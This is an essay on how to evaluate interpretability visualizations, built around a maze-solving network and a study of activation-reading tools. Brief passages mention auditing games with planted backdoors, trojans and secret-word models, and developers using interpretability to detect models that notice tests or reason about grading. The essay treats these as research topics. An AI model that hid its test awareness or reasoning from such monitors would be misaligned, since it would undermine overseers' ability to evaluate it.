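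The analogy is right about selection. Suppose a unit responds to nothing people would recognise, but each setting of the method has a 10% chance of producing an image that looks meaningful. If a researcher tries ten settings and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting at least one such image is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Readers who see only that image can't tell how many of the other nine looked like noise.

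But an adjusted image contains some reliable information. The image does activate the unit, and anyone can measure how strongly, whereas an effect that a psychologist found by adjusting the analysis may not exist. Some adjustments also correct known faults, such as the checkerboard pattern that certain layers produce. And if researchers choose the settings using five units and then draw a thousand others with the same settings, those thousand had no influence on the choice. If the image for one of them shows feathers and the image for another shows wheels, the difference must come mostly from the units, and otherwise from randomness in the starting image.

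In another respect, adjusting a visualization is worse than adjusting an analysis. A chance result in psychology will usually disappear when someone repeats the study with new participants, but a bias in a visualization method will persist across units. If a penalty turns fine stripes into broad ones for one unit, it will tend to do so for the next, and the repetition may look like confirmation. Exposing such a bias requires an untrained network, planted structure or inputs chosen to contradict the visualization.

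The essay defends exploratory images as a necessary first step and suggests that they show the part of a unit's behavior that is easiest to understand. Even that may be too strong a claim, since the penalty alone could make an image clear.

### Pictures as checks on a model

So far, this section has treated each look as a kind of significance test, with "nothing is there" as the hypothesis to reject. Hullman and Gelman instead regard every exploratory graph as a check on a model, even if the viewer has never stated the model, because a pattern is surprising only in relation to what someone expected. For instance, people compare a histogram with a bell curve, or a scatterplot with a straight line. Hullman and Gelman recommend working out the implicit model and then replacing it with a better one, because the viewer learns more from departures from a better model.

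This suits the maze network. Nobody expected the network to ignore the walls, so a picture showing that it doesn't is hardly a discovery. A better model for the layer halfway through would predict the 128 activations at each position from the walls, paths and corners nearby. Trim could fit that model, subtract its predictions from the real activations and colour the remainders. If the largest were around the cheese, he would know that the layer contains something about the cheese that the walls don't explain. Removing the predictable part might also make the cheese easier to see, since differences in the other 117 channels could otherwise hide it.

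Stating the model also lets others criticize the viewer's expectations. A colleague who sees the remainders could object that the model ignores the distance to the edge of the maze, and Trim could add that distance. If the model were unstated, the two might disagree about whether the picture is surprising without knowing why.

Hullman and Gelman don't claim that this protects people from false discoveries. They accept the evidence that users of visual tools often draw conclusions that call for further analysis, and they want software to make that analysis easier. Someone who inspects 40 sets of remainders will still find a few interesting shapes by chance. But if the researcher states a model, a computer can generate data in which it is true, which shows how large chance departures from the model usually are. A lineup does this with one model, usually a very simple one.

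### Comparing the remedies

Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed, as Pu and Kay (2018) recall in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*. He also described a stage between exploring and confirming, in which an analyst roughly sorts patterns into those too weak to keep, those that need careful analysis, and those so clear that they often don't need it. Several remedies can help with this sorting, and they catch different errors.

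| Remedy | Error it can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs | The pattern occurs only in the inputs the researcher explored | The method draws the pattern for any input |
| A second training seed | The pattern is an accident of one training run | Both networks share the same training data and drawing method |
| A frozen procedure | The researcher adjusts the settings for each picture | Earlier adjustments favour clear pictures in general |
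| A log of views | The write-up shows three pictures and omits 200 | The log lists pictures but not what the viewer compared |
| Randomly chosen units | The write-up shows only the clearest units | A few units may be unrepresentative |
| Statistical control | Chance produces some patterns among many | Most pictures don't come with a p-value |

Zgraggen and colleagues compared some of these remedies on their participants' findings. According to Garg and Wang, running a statistical test on each finding with the same data reduced the false discovery rate to 11%. Testing with fresh data reduced it to 4.6%, close to the 5% that the tests allowed. Testing with the original data but correcting for every comparison participants had made, including those they hadn't reported, reduced it to 6%. Correcting for a complete count of comparisons can therefore work almost as well as using fresh data. But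 getting that count required eye tracking and interviews, and an ordinary software log would not record many of the comparisons.

De Stefani and colleagues list three drawbacks of holding data back. A pattern seen in the first part of the data doesn't count as a finding until the second part confirms it, which is awkward when each observation leads to the next. Splitting the data also leaves less for each part, so real patterns are easier to miss. And a researcher who tests several patterns on the held-back part still has to correct for the number of tests. Having less data in each part is hardly a problem for the maze network, because a program can generate as many new mazes as Trim wants, but it could be serious for a network that reads rare medical scans.

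A second training seed means training the same kind of network again from different random starting weights. This takes more compute than testing on new mazes, but it can show whether networks trained this way tend to have the pattern, which new mazes can't. The claim being tested can't depend on a channel's number, because channel 55 in the second network will probably do something unrelated. The researcher should instead look for any channels that follow the cheese. If there are none, the original finding may still be true of the first network.

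The easiest remedy in a write-up is to show units chosen at random. If a tenth of a layer's units have clear pictures, the chance that five chosen at random all do is one in 100,000, so five clear pictures would be strong evidence that clear ones are common. Five hand-picked pictures would show only that the layer has at least five such units. Small random samples still give imprecise estimates. If two out of ten randomly chosen units have clear pictures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

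Statistical control during exploration is the most demanding approach. Zhao and colleagues' system, AWARE, tracks hypotheses as the user works. By default, a chart of the whole dataset doesn't count as a test, but a chart of a selected part counts as a test of whether that part differs from the whole. Users can overrule either assumption. Standard ways of controlling the false discovery rate require all the results before any can be judged, so AWARE builds on α-investing. In this method, the user starts with an allowance of error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery.

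For ndisp, a lineup could supply the p-values, but the number of null pictures needed quickly becomes impractical. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 looks, each would need a p-value of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which takes at least 799 null pictures. If Trim picked the three most promising patterns and tested only those in a newly trained network, each would need a p-value of at most 0.05/3, or 1/60, which takes at least 59. Testing them on new mazes in the same network wouldn't justify the smaller number, because that network is where he found the patterns.

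## Does the tool help anyone do a task better?

Testing a pattern on new mazes and a second trained network can show that it is real, but not that anyone needed the visualization to find it or can do anything better after seeing it. Researchers who build exploratory tools for other fields have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, mostly using questionnaires, counts of insights, long case studies and expert ratings.

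### Liking a tool and learning from it

NeuroViz is a browser tool that animates the training of a small network. Green pulses show activations moving forward, red pulses show the error moving back, and each weight changes only when the error signal reaches its neuron. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared it with six established tools. Thirty-one graduate students used each of the seven tools for five to seven minutes, in random order and with no set task. They then answered questions about usability, effort and trust, and 30 of them ranked five of the tools.

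NeuroViz had the highest average score on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. It scored 81 out of 100, which wasn't significantly higher than the 78 for TensorFlow Playground, an older and widely used tool. Among the five ranked tools, NeuroViz came first overall and for usefulness, where its average rank was 2.23 against 2.30 for TensorFlow Playground. TensorFlow Playground came first for clarity and trustworthiness.

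Sharma and Rawassizadeh didn't test what the students knew before or after using a tool, so none of these numbers measures learning, which they leave to future work. The students did rate how much each tool improved their understanding, but someone who has just watched a smooth animation may feel they understand more and still be unable to answer any question they couldn't answer before. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. That question covered all seven tools, so the answers aren't evidence for NeuroViz in particular.

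A test of learning would need a different design. Each person should use only one tool, because someone who learns from the first tool how errors travel back through a network would still know it when using the second. Every group would answer similar questions before and after using its tool, such as which of two weights will change more in the next step, and the researchers would compare the improvements. The students in this study would have been a poor choice for such a test because they had already covered the subject in their courses and might have answered most questions correctly at the start.

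Questionnaires are still a good way to find faults that make a tool hard to use and therefore hard to learn from. For example, several students wanted the network to stay visible while they changed its settings.

### Counting insights

Saraiya, North and Duca tried to measure what people get out of a tool without setting them any tasks. In *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (2005), they define an insight as an individual observation about the data. Thirty people with biology degrees each explored one of three datasets about gene activity, using one of five tools that was new to them. After a 15-minute tutorial, they thought aloud as they worked and stopped when they felt they had nothing more to find.

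The researchers later counted the distinct observations in the videos, and a biologist gave each one a value from 1 to 5. A remark that one gene was high in one experiment got a 1 or 2, and an observation that created, supported or contradicted a hypothesis got a 4 or 5.

Every 10 to 15 minutes, participants also estimated what percentage of the possible insights they had reached. With two of the tools, Spotfire and GeneSpring, these estimates kept rising after people had stopped reporting new insights. Saraiya and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants were becoming more confident that they hadn't missed much. But researchers who had collected only the estimates would have recorded steady progress after the discoveries had stopped.

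Two people who used a tool called HCE reported false insights. They may have read the colour scale backwards, or not realised that HCE had rearranged the rows and columns to put similar ones together. The researchers could recognise these errors because they had an expert who knew the data. Nobody knows the middle layers of the maze network that well, so a simple count of insights for ndisp would include false ones. Most of the findings that Zgraggen and colleagues checked against generated data were false. An insight count for a network therefore needs planted structure or a separate test of each observation.

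Insight counts are also hard to compare between studies because researchers define insights differently, as Smuc, Mayr and colleagues point out in *To score or not to score?* (2009). The groups are often small too. Saraiya and colleagues had six people per tool and two for each combination of tool and dataset. HCE produced the fewest insights overall but did best on the virus data, a result that came from two people and could easily depend on who they were.

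### Following experts for weeks

Beginners in a short session may get much less out of a tool than experts who use it for longer. Shneiderman and Plaisant, in *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (2006), recommend studying three to five experts for several weeks or months while they work on their own problems. In their example, which also involves HCE, five experts agreed to use the tool for up to six weeks, with one hour of observation a week, and two dropped out. They report that the other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made important discoveries, such as a strong link between a particular gene and body composition.

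The tool that produced the fewest insights in one study led to three discoveries in the other. The experts had more time and were working on questions they cared about. They also had a feature that the earlier study lacked, which helps people find interesting charts quickly. The researchers trained them, gave them extra help and improved the software on request. Shneiderman and Plaisant want researchers to become almost a partner or assistant to the expert. This is a good way to learn what a tool needs, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the same experts would have discovered with ordinary charts and an equally attentive assistant.

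Shneiderman and Plaisant also advise researchers to document the method that the new tool replaces, which allows at least a rough comparison. The measure of success is whether the experts succeed in their own work. According to *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a page from their laboratory, HCIL, some of these studies have led to papers in scientific journals in the experts' fields. Journal reviewers can provide an independent check on a discovery, such as a claim about a gene, but not on whether the tool was necessary.

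Trim could ask three people who already study small game-playing networks to use ndisp on those networks for a month. Each would first write down what they planned to try without it.

### Rating a tool's value

Stasko argues in *Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations* (2014) that fixed tasks miss the main benefit of a visualization. A typical test might ask how much a Ford Taurus costs, but people could find that in a spreadsheet. He proposes a descriptive formula,

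V = T + I + E + C,

in which the value V of a visualization consists of the time it saves (T), the insights and questions it prompts (I), the overall sense of the data it gives (E), and the confidence and knowledge it inspires about the data and their context (C).

*A Heuristic Approach to Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations* (Wall, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2018) turned this into 21 statements that experts rate from 1 to 7. Fifteen visualization experts rated three student projects that displayed the same data about American colleges. The projects' average scores were 5.30, 4.67 and 3.96, which ranked them in the same order as the course instructors' assessments. Wall and colleagues estimate that five raters would be enough for consistent results. But many of the experts who sent comments were sceptical, and a frequent objection was that their ratings would depend on the task.

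The agreement shows that experts and instructors recognise similar qualities in a design. Nobody tested whether people who used the highest-rated project knew more about colleges afterwards. The C in the formula is a particular problem for an unfamiliar network, because a clear but false picture can inspire a lot of confidence. Wall and colleagues partly address this by asking about data quality and whether the visualization misleads. But their raters all knew universities well, and someone rating ndisp would have no comparable knowledge of the maze network.

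### What uplift requires

Uplift is performance on a task with the tool minus performance without it, all else equal. Suppose people answer 70% of the questions about a network correctly after 30 minutes with ndisp, and 50% after 10 minutes without it. The difference is 20 points, but if the people without ndisp also get 30 minutes and reach 65%, the uplift is 5 points, and the other 15 came from the extra time.

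Both groups also have to put in similar effort. People may try harder when the author of a new tool is teaching them to use it, so the comparison group should get equally good training in its own method. It is harder to give both groups the same information, because supplying information may be the tool's purpose. For ndisp, only a comparison with the grey printouts, which contain the same activations, would show whether Trim's way of drawing them helps.

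Finally, the researcher must be able to check the answer without the tool. "Explain how the network finds the cheese" is a poor task, because two people could give different explanations and nobody could score them. "Choose three channels to switch off so that the mouse ignores the cheese" is much better, because the researcher can run the altered network on 200 mazes and count how often this happens. It also avoids Stasko's objection, because nobody could look up the answer in a spreadsheet.

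### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured uplift for tools that read a language model's activations. They first needed thousands of questions with known answers about behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produces them in four steps:

1. A program gives the model under study thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
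2. Claude Opus 4.6, another language model, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new responses each time. A separate model answers the fixed question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour after each edit.
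4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation that Opus proposes. The researchers keep investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma's response gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but it is actually 2 to 11. This kind of mistake occurred in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus changed only the names of the two inputs, to a and b, it occurred in one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

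The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The false claims were plausible because Opus had considered those edits worth trying. These labels came from the measured rates, so they didn't depend on whether Opus's explanation was right.

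Other models then filtered out claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect didn't recur, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B. Each run cost about $3,300 in Opus fees.

### No uplift from three tools

For the main test, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison condition, it had nothing else. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

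- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor chooses part of the conversation and asks about it.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at each chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels.

The table gives the results for Gemma, including those for two other predictors. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

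| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two significantly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues tried to find an effect by varying the number of tool calls and tokens, rewriting the instructions, and having another model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. At every number of tool calls and tokens they allowed, using a tool changed Opus 4.8's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was clearly distinguishable from zero.

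The design of the comparison also favoured the tools, because predictors with a tool had all the information the others had and could gather more. The filters might have selected for claims that a careful reader could judge from the conversation alone, but the result was the same without them. Members of the team had helped to develop the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

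### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did influence the predictors' answers. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. With the natural-language autoencoder, it mostly switched to expecting no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. There were 612 false claims and 682 true ones, so overall accuracy fell by about two points.

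In one example from an earlier run, the tool misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and when Opus changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. From the conversation alone, the predictor gave a 56% probability that this edit would change Gemma's behaviour. When it also had the autoencoder's descriptions, which often mentioned famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma was naming a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%.

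The descriptions helped in another case. Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the predictor had to judge whether Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. All the descriptions mentioned optimization and none mentioned the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly raised its estimate of the probability that Gemma would do so from 25% to 72%.

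Karvonen and colleagues think the tools usually reveal the concepts involved but not the relationship between them. Of the 479 true claims they checked, only three had descriptions explicitly stating that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by just 0.001, so the clues mostly repeated what a reader could already see.

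### Planted and natural behaviour

The same kinds of tools have helped in earlier tests with planted behaviour, including some of Sheshadri and colleagues' audits. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the behaviour's cause lies. Fine-tuning a model to have one odd behaviour often leaves concepts in its activations that are unrelated to the prompt. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. In natural cases like the randomNum mistake, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so the predictor learns nothing new from a tool that reports that Gemma is representing "max" and "min".

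This convincingly explains how the tools could succeed in one setting and fail in the other, but the settings also differ in another way. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas a CHIVE claim includes both the behaviour and its suspected cause, and the task is only to judge whether they are connected. The tools might help people think of possibilities but not choose between them, wherever the behaviour came from. Someone could test this by running CHIVE on fine-tuned models, with the same kind of question about their planted behaviours. If the tools helped there, the difference between planted and natural causes would be the better explanation.

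### A proxy for harder questions

People who can make an edit and run the model don't need a tool to predict the edit's effect. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat the prediction task as a proxy for questions that are harder to settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it secretly recognised a test. If a tool fails on the proxy, that suggests it would also do badly on those questions, though they may depend on information that the proxy doesn't test.

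The researchers also limited the tools to reading activations. Predictors who could change the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and changing the activations would come close to doing the same. This limit rules out methods like Mini and colleagues' swap of cheese activations, which can reveal causal relationships.

No one knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. On new investigations, both improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone, but neither clearly exceeded it. Opus may already have been near the limit, in which case no tool could have raised scores much.

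The result applies to visualizations only by analogy, because all three tools return text and the predictors were language models, not people. But ndisp could have the same weakness. Its colours may show that a layer distinguishes the cheese from the corner without showing which of them the mouse acts on. A circuit graph has arrows meant to show causes. Karvonen and colleagues think that predicting causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits, but they didn't test a tool with that access.

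### What adoption shows

If other researchers choose to use a tool, they presumably expect it to help, but they may be wrong. t-SNE is popular, for example, but Jeon and colleagues found that researchers often use it for tasks it does badly. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs that Google had released for Gemma, and existing feature labels from Neuronpedia, an online reference for exploring networks. A count of these tools' users would include them, even though the features didn't help their predictors.

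Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used interpretability tools to assess its own models. Karvonen and colleagues point to its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), for which it used the tools to look for signs that a model has noticed a test without mentioning it, or is reasoning about how someone will grade it. This shows that people with practical decisions to make consider the tools worth consulting. However, most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them, because nobody knows the right answers. Anthropic also employs people who build these tools, so its use of them isn't independent adoption.

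Published discoveries are better evidence than use alone, as long as the tool was necessary to make them. The 2026 paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders describes four cases in which the tool suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data wrongly paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours, but not their causes, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times per behaviour for its five best guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten for every combination of model and behaviour, and usually much more often.

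This suggests that people could have thought of these causes without the tool. But the test was small, and the researchers who described the behaviours already knew the answers, which might have influenced their wording. A tool could also help by showing which of three good guesses is right. CHIVE tests roughly that, and the tools didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues still see a use for the tools in scanning large numbers of conversations for anything strange, which their experiment didn't measure.

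A tool may be useful even if few people use it. A researcher whom Davis interviewed about visualization tools worried that colleagues might be reluctant to try new ones. People's plans to use a tool are weak evidence that it's useful. NeuroViz was the tool that students most often said they would use regularly, with 10 mentions, but Sharma and Rawassizadeh didn't follow up to see whether anyone did.

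Trim could ask everyone who downloads ndisp what they tried, what they found, how they checked their findings without ndisp, and whether they still use it three months later. He would also need answers from people who gave up, since satisfied users are the most likely to write to him.

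## What should an exploratory project commit to in advance?

Most tests of a visualization require the researcher to have a claim to test. Someone who has just begun to look at a network may not have one yet, and researchers disagree about whether work at that stage should be tested at all.

### Is looking enough?

Olah and Jermyn make the best case for looking first in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that young sciences start with observations and develop measurements later. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Researchers in an established field can test theories against each other because they know which ones are plausible, but a physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation they could think of for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still at that early stage, and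 researchers can't identify a missing hypothesis from a single number.

Olah and Jermyn also distrust many of the field's metrics. Some papers define a number and measure it very carefully but never show that it tracks the property of interest. Olah and Jermyn compare this to "Cargo-Cult Science". They say they nearly made a similar mistake in a study of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising until someone inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

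One way to decide whether an observation is real is to look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope easily meet this standard. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull things and never reported them, the cells would still be there. Similarly, if a pattern is striking enough, it can be convincing even when a researcher looked at 40 pictures and reported only one.

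But the structure also has to come from the network. Olah and Jermyn concede that some heatmaps look highly structured mostly because the underlying photograph is structured. The structure in ndisp's pictures could also come from the maze, so even by this standard they need a comparison with an untrained network.

Olah's wider approach also includes tests. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another writer's account, describes a more scientific kind of machine learning in which many researchers would simply catalogue what networks contain. It also describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher alters a network and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. For example, the altered network might classify images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. *Zoom In*, an article by Olah's team that came out of this approach, makes three specific claims about neural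 networks that others can test.

### Claims that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that this has sometimes caused illusory progress. They accept intuition as a source of hypotheses, but object when researchers don't go on to test them, because people can see what they already expect in a picture.

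Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example shows why longer inspection may not reveal what a neuron detects. Suppose a model learns to translate into Spanish from sentences in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which wouldn't be. Every training sentence fits both explanations, so only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can distinguish them.

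The same goes for the cheese and the top-right corner in the maze network. Trim could look at a thousand mazes like those used in training without learning whether a colour marks the cheese or the corner, but a single maze with the cheese at the bottom left might show which.

Lee and colleagues write about interpretability as a way to evaluate models, for instance to decide whether one is biased. They rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none clearly meets them all. Requiring all three seems right for evaluating models. If every early project had to meet them, however, there would be very little to publish, and the requirement seems excessive for a hunch that nobody has acted on yet.

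### Does a true claim have to be useful?

Casper, who led the study that planted trojans in an image classifier, takes the engineer's view that even a measured and falsifiable claim is worth little unless it helps someone do something with a network. If a unit's feature visualization looks like a dog, checking that photographs of dogs activate the unit is a weak test. It would be more convincing if switching the unit off changed the network's behaviour in the way the claim implies.

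Casper is right that if researchers judge methods by how clear the results look, the field will favour methods that explain simple things well and papers that show only their best cases. But tools often take time to become useful. A first version may show something true and still be too clumsy to save anyone time. If its author had to demonstrate a benefit immediately, the easiest way would be to pick an easy task. Tests of usefulness are also open to ordinary statistical errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the concern with usefulness but points out that a benchmark without a null or an estimate of uncertainty can still produce false findings.

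The same paper exempts exploratory work from its framework, along with studies of what people understand from a display. The exemption for exploratory work is reasonable, since someone generating hypotheses hasn't yet claimed that any of them is true. But it's easy to abuse, because a researcher whose test fails can decide afterwards that the work was exploratory. The exemption is therefore useful only if the researcher claims it before seeing the result.

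### Should readings converge?

Some visualization researchers question whether a picture needs one correct reading. In *Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?*, Benito-Santos, Windhager and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 studies of visualizations for the humanities, where scholars often value several well-argued readings of a text over agreement on one. They describe a proposal to judge such work by whether it is informed, reflexive, abundant, plausible, resonant and transparent. People in this tradition also evaluate a picture by responding with objections or pictures of their own.

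Trim could colour the same layer with rgb-projection and with the hyperbrush, publish both results, and invite other people to recolour it. Differences among the results would expose assumptions that are hard to see in a single picture. But a network differs from a poem because the mouse turns left or right whatever anyone thinks of the colours. If two readings predict different moves in the same maze, at least one of them is wrong. Collecting many readings is a good way to find hypotheses, but it can't settle which of them describes the network.

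Benito-Santos and colleagues also scored the rigour of each evaluation in their survey and sorted the studies into eight groups. The group in which authors simply walked the reader through their own tool had the lowest average score, 0.92. The group in which authors recorded how people used the tool and combined this with interviews, tests and other methods had the highest, 3.53. The surveyors chose what counted as rigorous, which may partly explain why studies with several methods scored higher. It is harder to dispute their finding that experts were the intended users of 87% of the tools, but only 31% were tested with experts.

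### Producing a hypothesis or showing that it is true

Much of this disagreement disappears once researchers state what they are claiming. Someone could agree with both sides, because Olah and Jermyn defend work that produces hypotheses, while Leavitt and Morcos criticize work that presents hypotheses as results.

ndisp did produce a hypothesis. Trim's project page, *n dimensional interactive scatter plot ndisp*, calls it "melt fill". Flood fill is an algorithm that spreads outward from one square through all the squares connected to it, like the paint bucket in a drawing program. Trim suspects that the network does something similar while also melting the maze down into simpler shapes, since it has no use for a dead end or for the wiggles in a corridor without branches.

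The claim that looking at the colours suggested melt fill needs only an honest account of what happened, but the claim that the network melts the maze needs tests that could contradict it. Toolmakers usually care most about a third claim, that ndisp is a good way to find hypotheses. This claim also needs testing, even in exploratory work, because it is about the tool and could be false even if melt fill turned out to be true.

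Trim is careful about most of this, but the page also says the work feels like "substantial progress" in interpreting activations directly, and it reports no test of that claim.

If melt fill were true but nobody could do anything with it, Casper's engineer would be unimpressed, while Olah and Jermyn would probably reply that nobody could have predicted what cells would be good for. No experiment on the maze network will resolve this disagreement, but a project can at least say in advance whether it is aiming for a true finding or for one that people can also use.

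### Turning a hunch into a prediction

Melt fill is currently too vague to be proved wrong, because nearly any change from layer to layer could count as melting. A more precise version might compare two edits to the same maze, each turning one open square into wall. The first fills the end of an empty dead end, and the second blocks the mouse's route to the cheese. For each layer, Trim would measure how far each edit moves the activations and divide the first distance by the second. If the network discards dead ends, this ratio should fall from layer to layer. In copies of the network with random weights, it should stay roughly level.

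The prediction should cover only the first half of the layers. Near the output, the ratio would probably fall in any network that can solve mazes, because only the second edit affects the correct move.

Trim also uses melt fill to explain why moving the cheese steered the mouse better than Mini and colleagues' edits to the activations. He suggests that by the edited layer the network may already have discarded what it needs to reach some parts of the maze. This is a neat explanation, but he proposed it after he knew the result. It would count for more if it predicted something new, for instance that the edits work less well for targets in dead ends than for equally distant targets in corridors that lead somewhere. If the edits worked equally well for both, that would count against the explanation.

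### A plan for the coloured mazes

Before anyone sees a test maze, Trim would write down which layer he will colour, the rule for assigning colours, how he will generate the mazes, what he will ask the viewers and what counts as a pass. The choice of layer matters because some layers make the test easier. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as "go up", "go right" and so on. These channels often point to the top-right corner even when the cheese is outside the 5 by 5 squares there. A colouring of that layer could let viewers predict the next move without learning much about how the network chose it. The layer halfway through would be a harder and more interesting test, but if Trim could choose after seeing the results, he would be tempted to report the last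 layer instead.

Posting the plan publicly makes it hard to revise quietly. The researchers who first studied this network did something similar. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) is a collection in which a post of predictions comes before the main results.

The thresholds in this plan are illustrative, and another project would need its own.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate test | Threshold | What a failure would mean |
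|---|---|---|---|
| The colours depend on training | Lineup of one colouring from the trained network and 19 from copies with random weights. Five viewers vote as one judge. | The group picks the real one | Trim can't present the pattern as something the network learned, though the colours may still describe its activations |
| Viewers agree on what the colours show | Five viewers study ten coloured mazes, then say which of four colours 40 marked squares in new, uncoloured mazes would have | Average kappa of at least 0.6 | The colours have no shared meaning yet, so Trim should fix them before running the next two tests |
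| The colours predict the agent's next move | Forward prediction by four viewers with colours and four without, on 20 mazes each | At least 12 more correct answers out of 80 with colours | A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible |
| The colours save a researcher time | Three researchers use grey printouts and ndisp, and three use printouts alone, to find channels to switch off so that the mouse ignores the cheese | All three with ndisp finish first | There is no good evidence of a saving, though so small a test could easily miss one |

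In the second test, viewers would agree on 25% of the squares by chance if the four colours were equally common. A kappa of 0.6 then means they agree on 70% (0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75). Trim should also compare the viewers' answers with the actual colours, since viewers can agree and still be wrong.

In the third test, if viewers are right about 65% of the time with or without colours, the group with colours has only about a 3% chance of getting at least 12 more answers right than the other group. If colours raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, that chance is a little under 80%, so even a benefit that large would fail the test about one time in five. These figures treat all the answers as independent, which makes the test look slightly more reliable than it is.

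The fourth test uses finishing order because six people are too few for averages to mean much. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six people finish first, so the ndisp users would take the first three places by luck one time in 20. With four people in each group, there are 70 ways to choose the first four. Trim could then allow one pair of people to finish in the wrong order, and the chance of passing by luck would be only 2 in 70.

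Both groups get the printouts because the task is about channels, and ndisp's colours combine them. The measured time should also include the time people spend learning ndisp. Before recruiting anyone, Trim should time a script that switches off channels automatically and tests the result. If the script finds a good set in five minutes, neither display saves time on this task.

Benito-Santos and colleagues suggest an affordable combination of recording what people do with a tool and interviewing them afterwards. That would suit the fourth test, since a log might show that the ndisp users spent half an hour rotating the scatter plot before looking at any channels.

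The order of the tests also matters. If viewers can't agree on what the colours mean, there is little reason to spend other people's time on the last two tests. If the lineup fails, Trim could still run the prediction test, but success might only mean that the colours make the maze easier to read.

A threshold should also depend on how the result will be used. If passing the lineup only leads Trim to spend another afternoon on the layer, 10 pictures instead of 20 would be fine, even though a group that was guessing would pick the real one 10% of the time. He would need a stricter test before telling other people to rely on the colours.

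### Judging the exploration itself

None of the four tests measures whether ndisp is good for finding hypotheses. To measure that, Trim could count the specific predictions that came out of a fixed period of exploration, and then count how many held on mazes he hadn't looked at. A prediction is specific if it names the inputs, the measurement and a result that would contradict it. Trim and Grayston's observation that every type of corner has exactly four groups is almost specific, unlike "the network cares about corners". They would only have to predict that the same clustering, without corrections by hand, will give four groups for every type in 50 new mazes.

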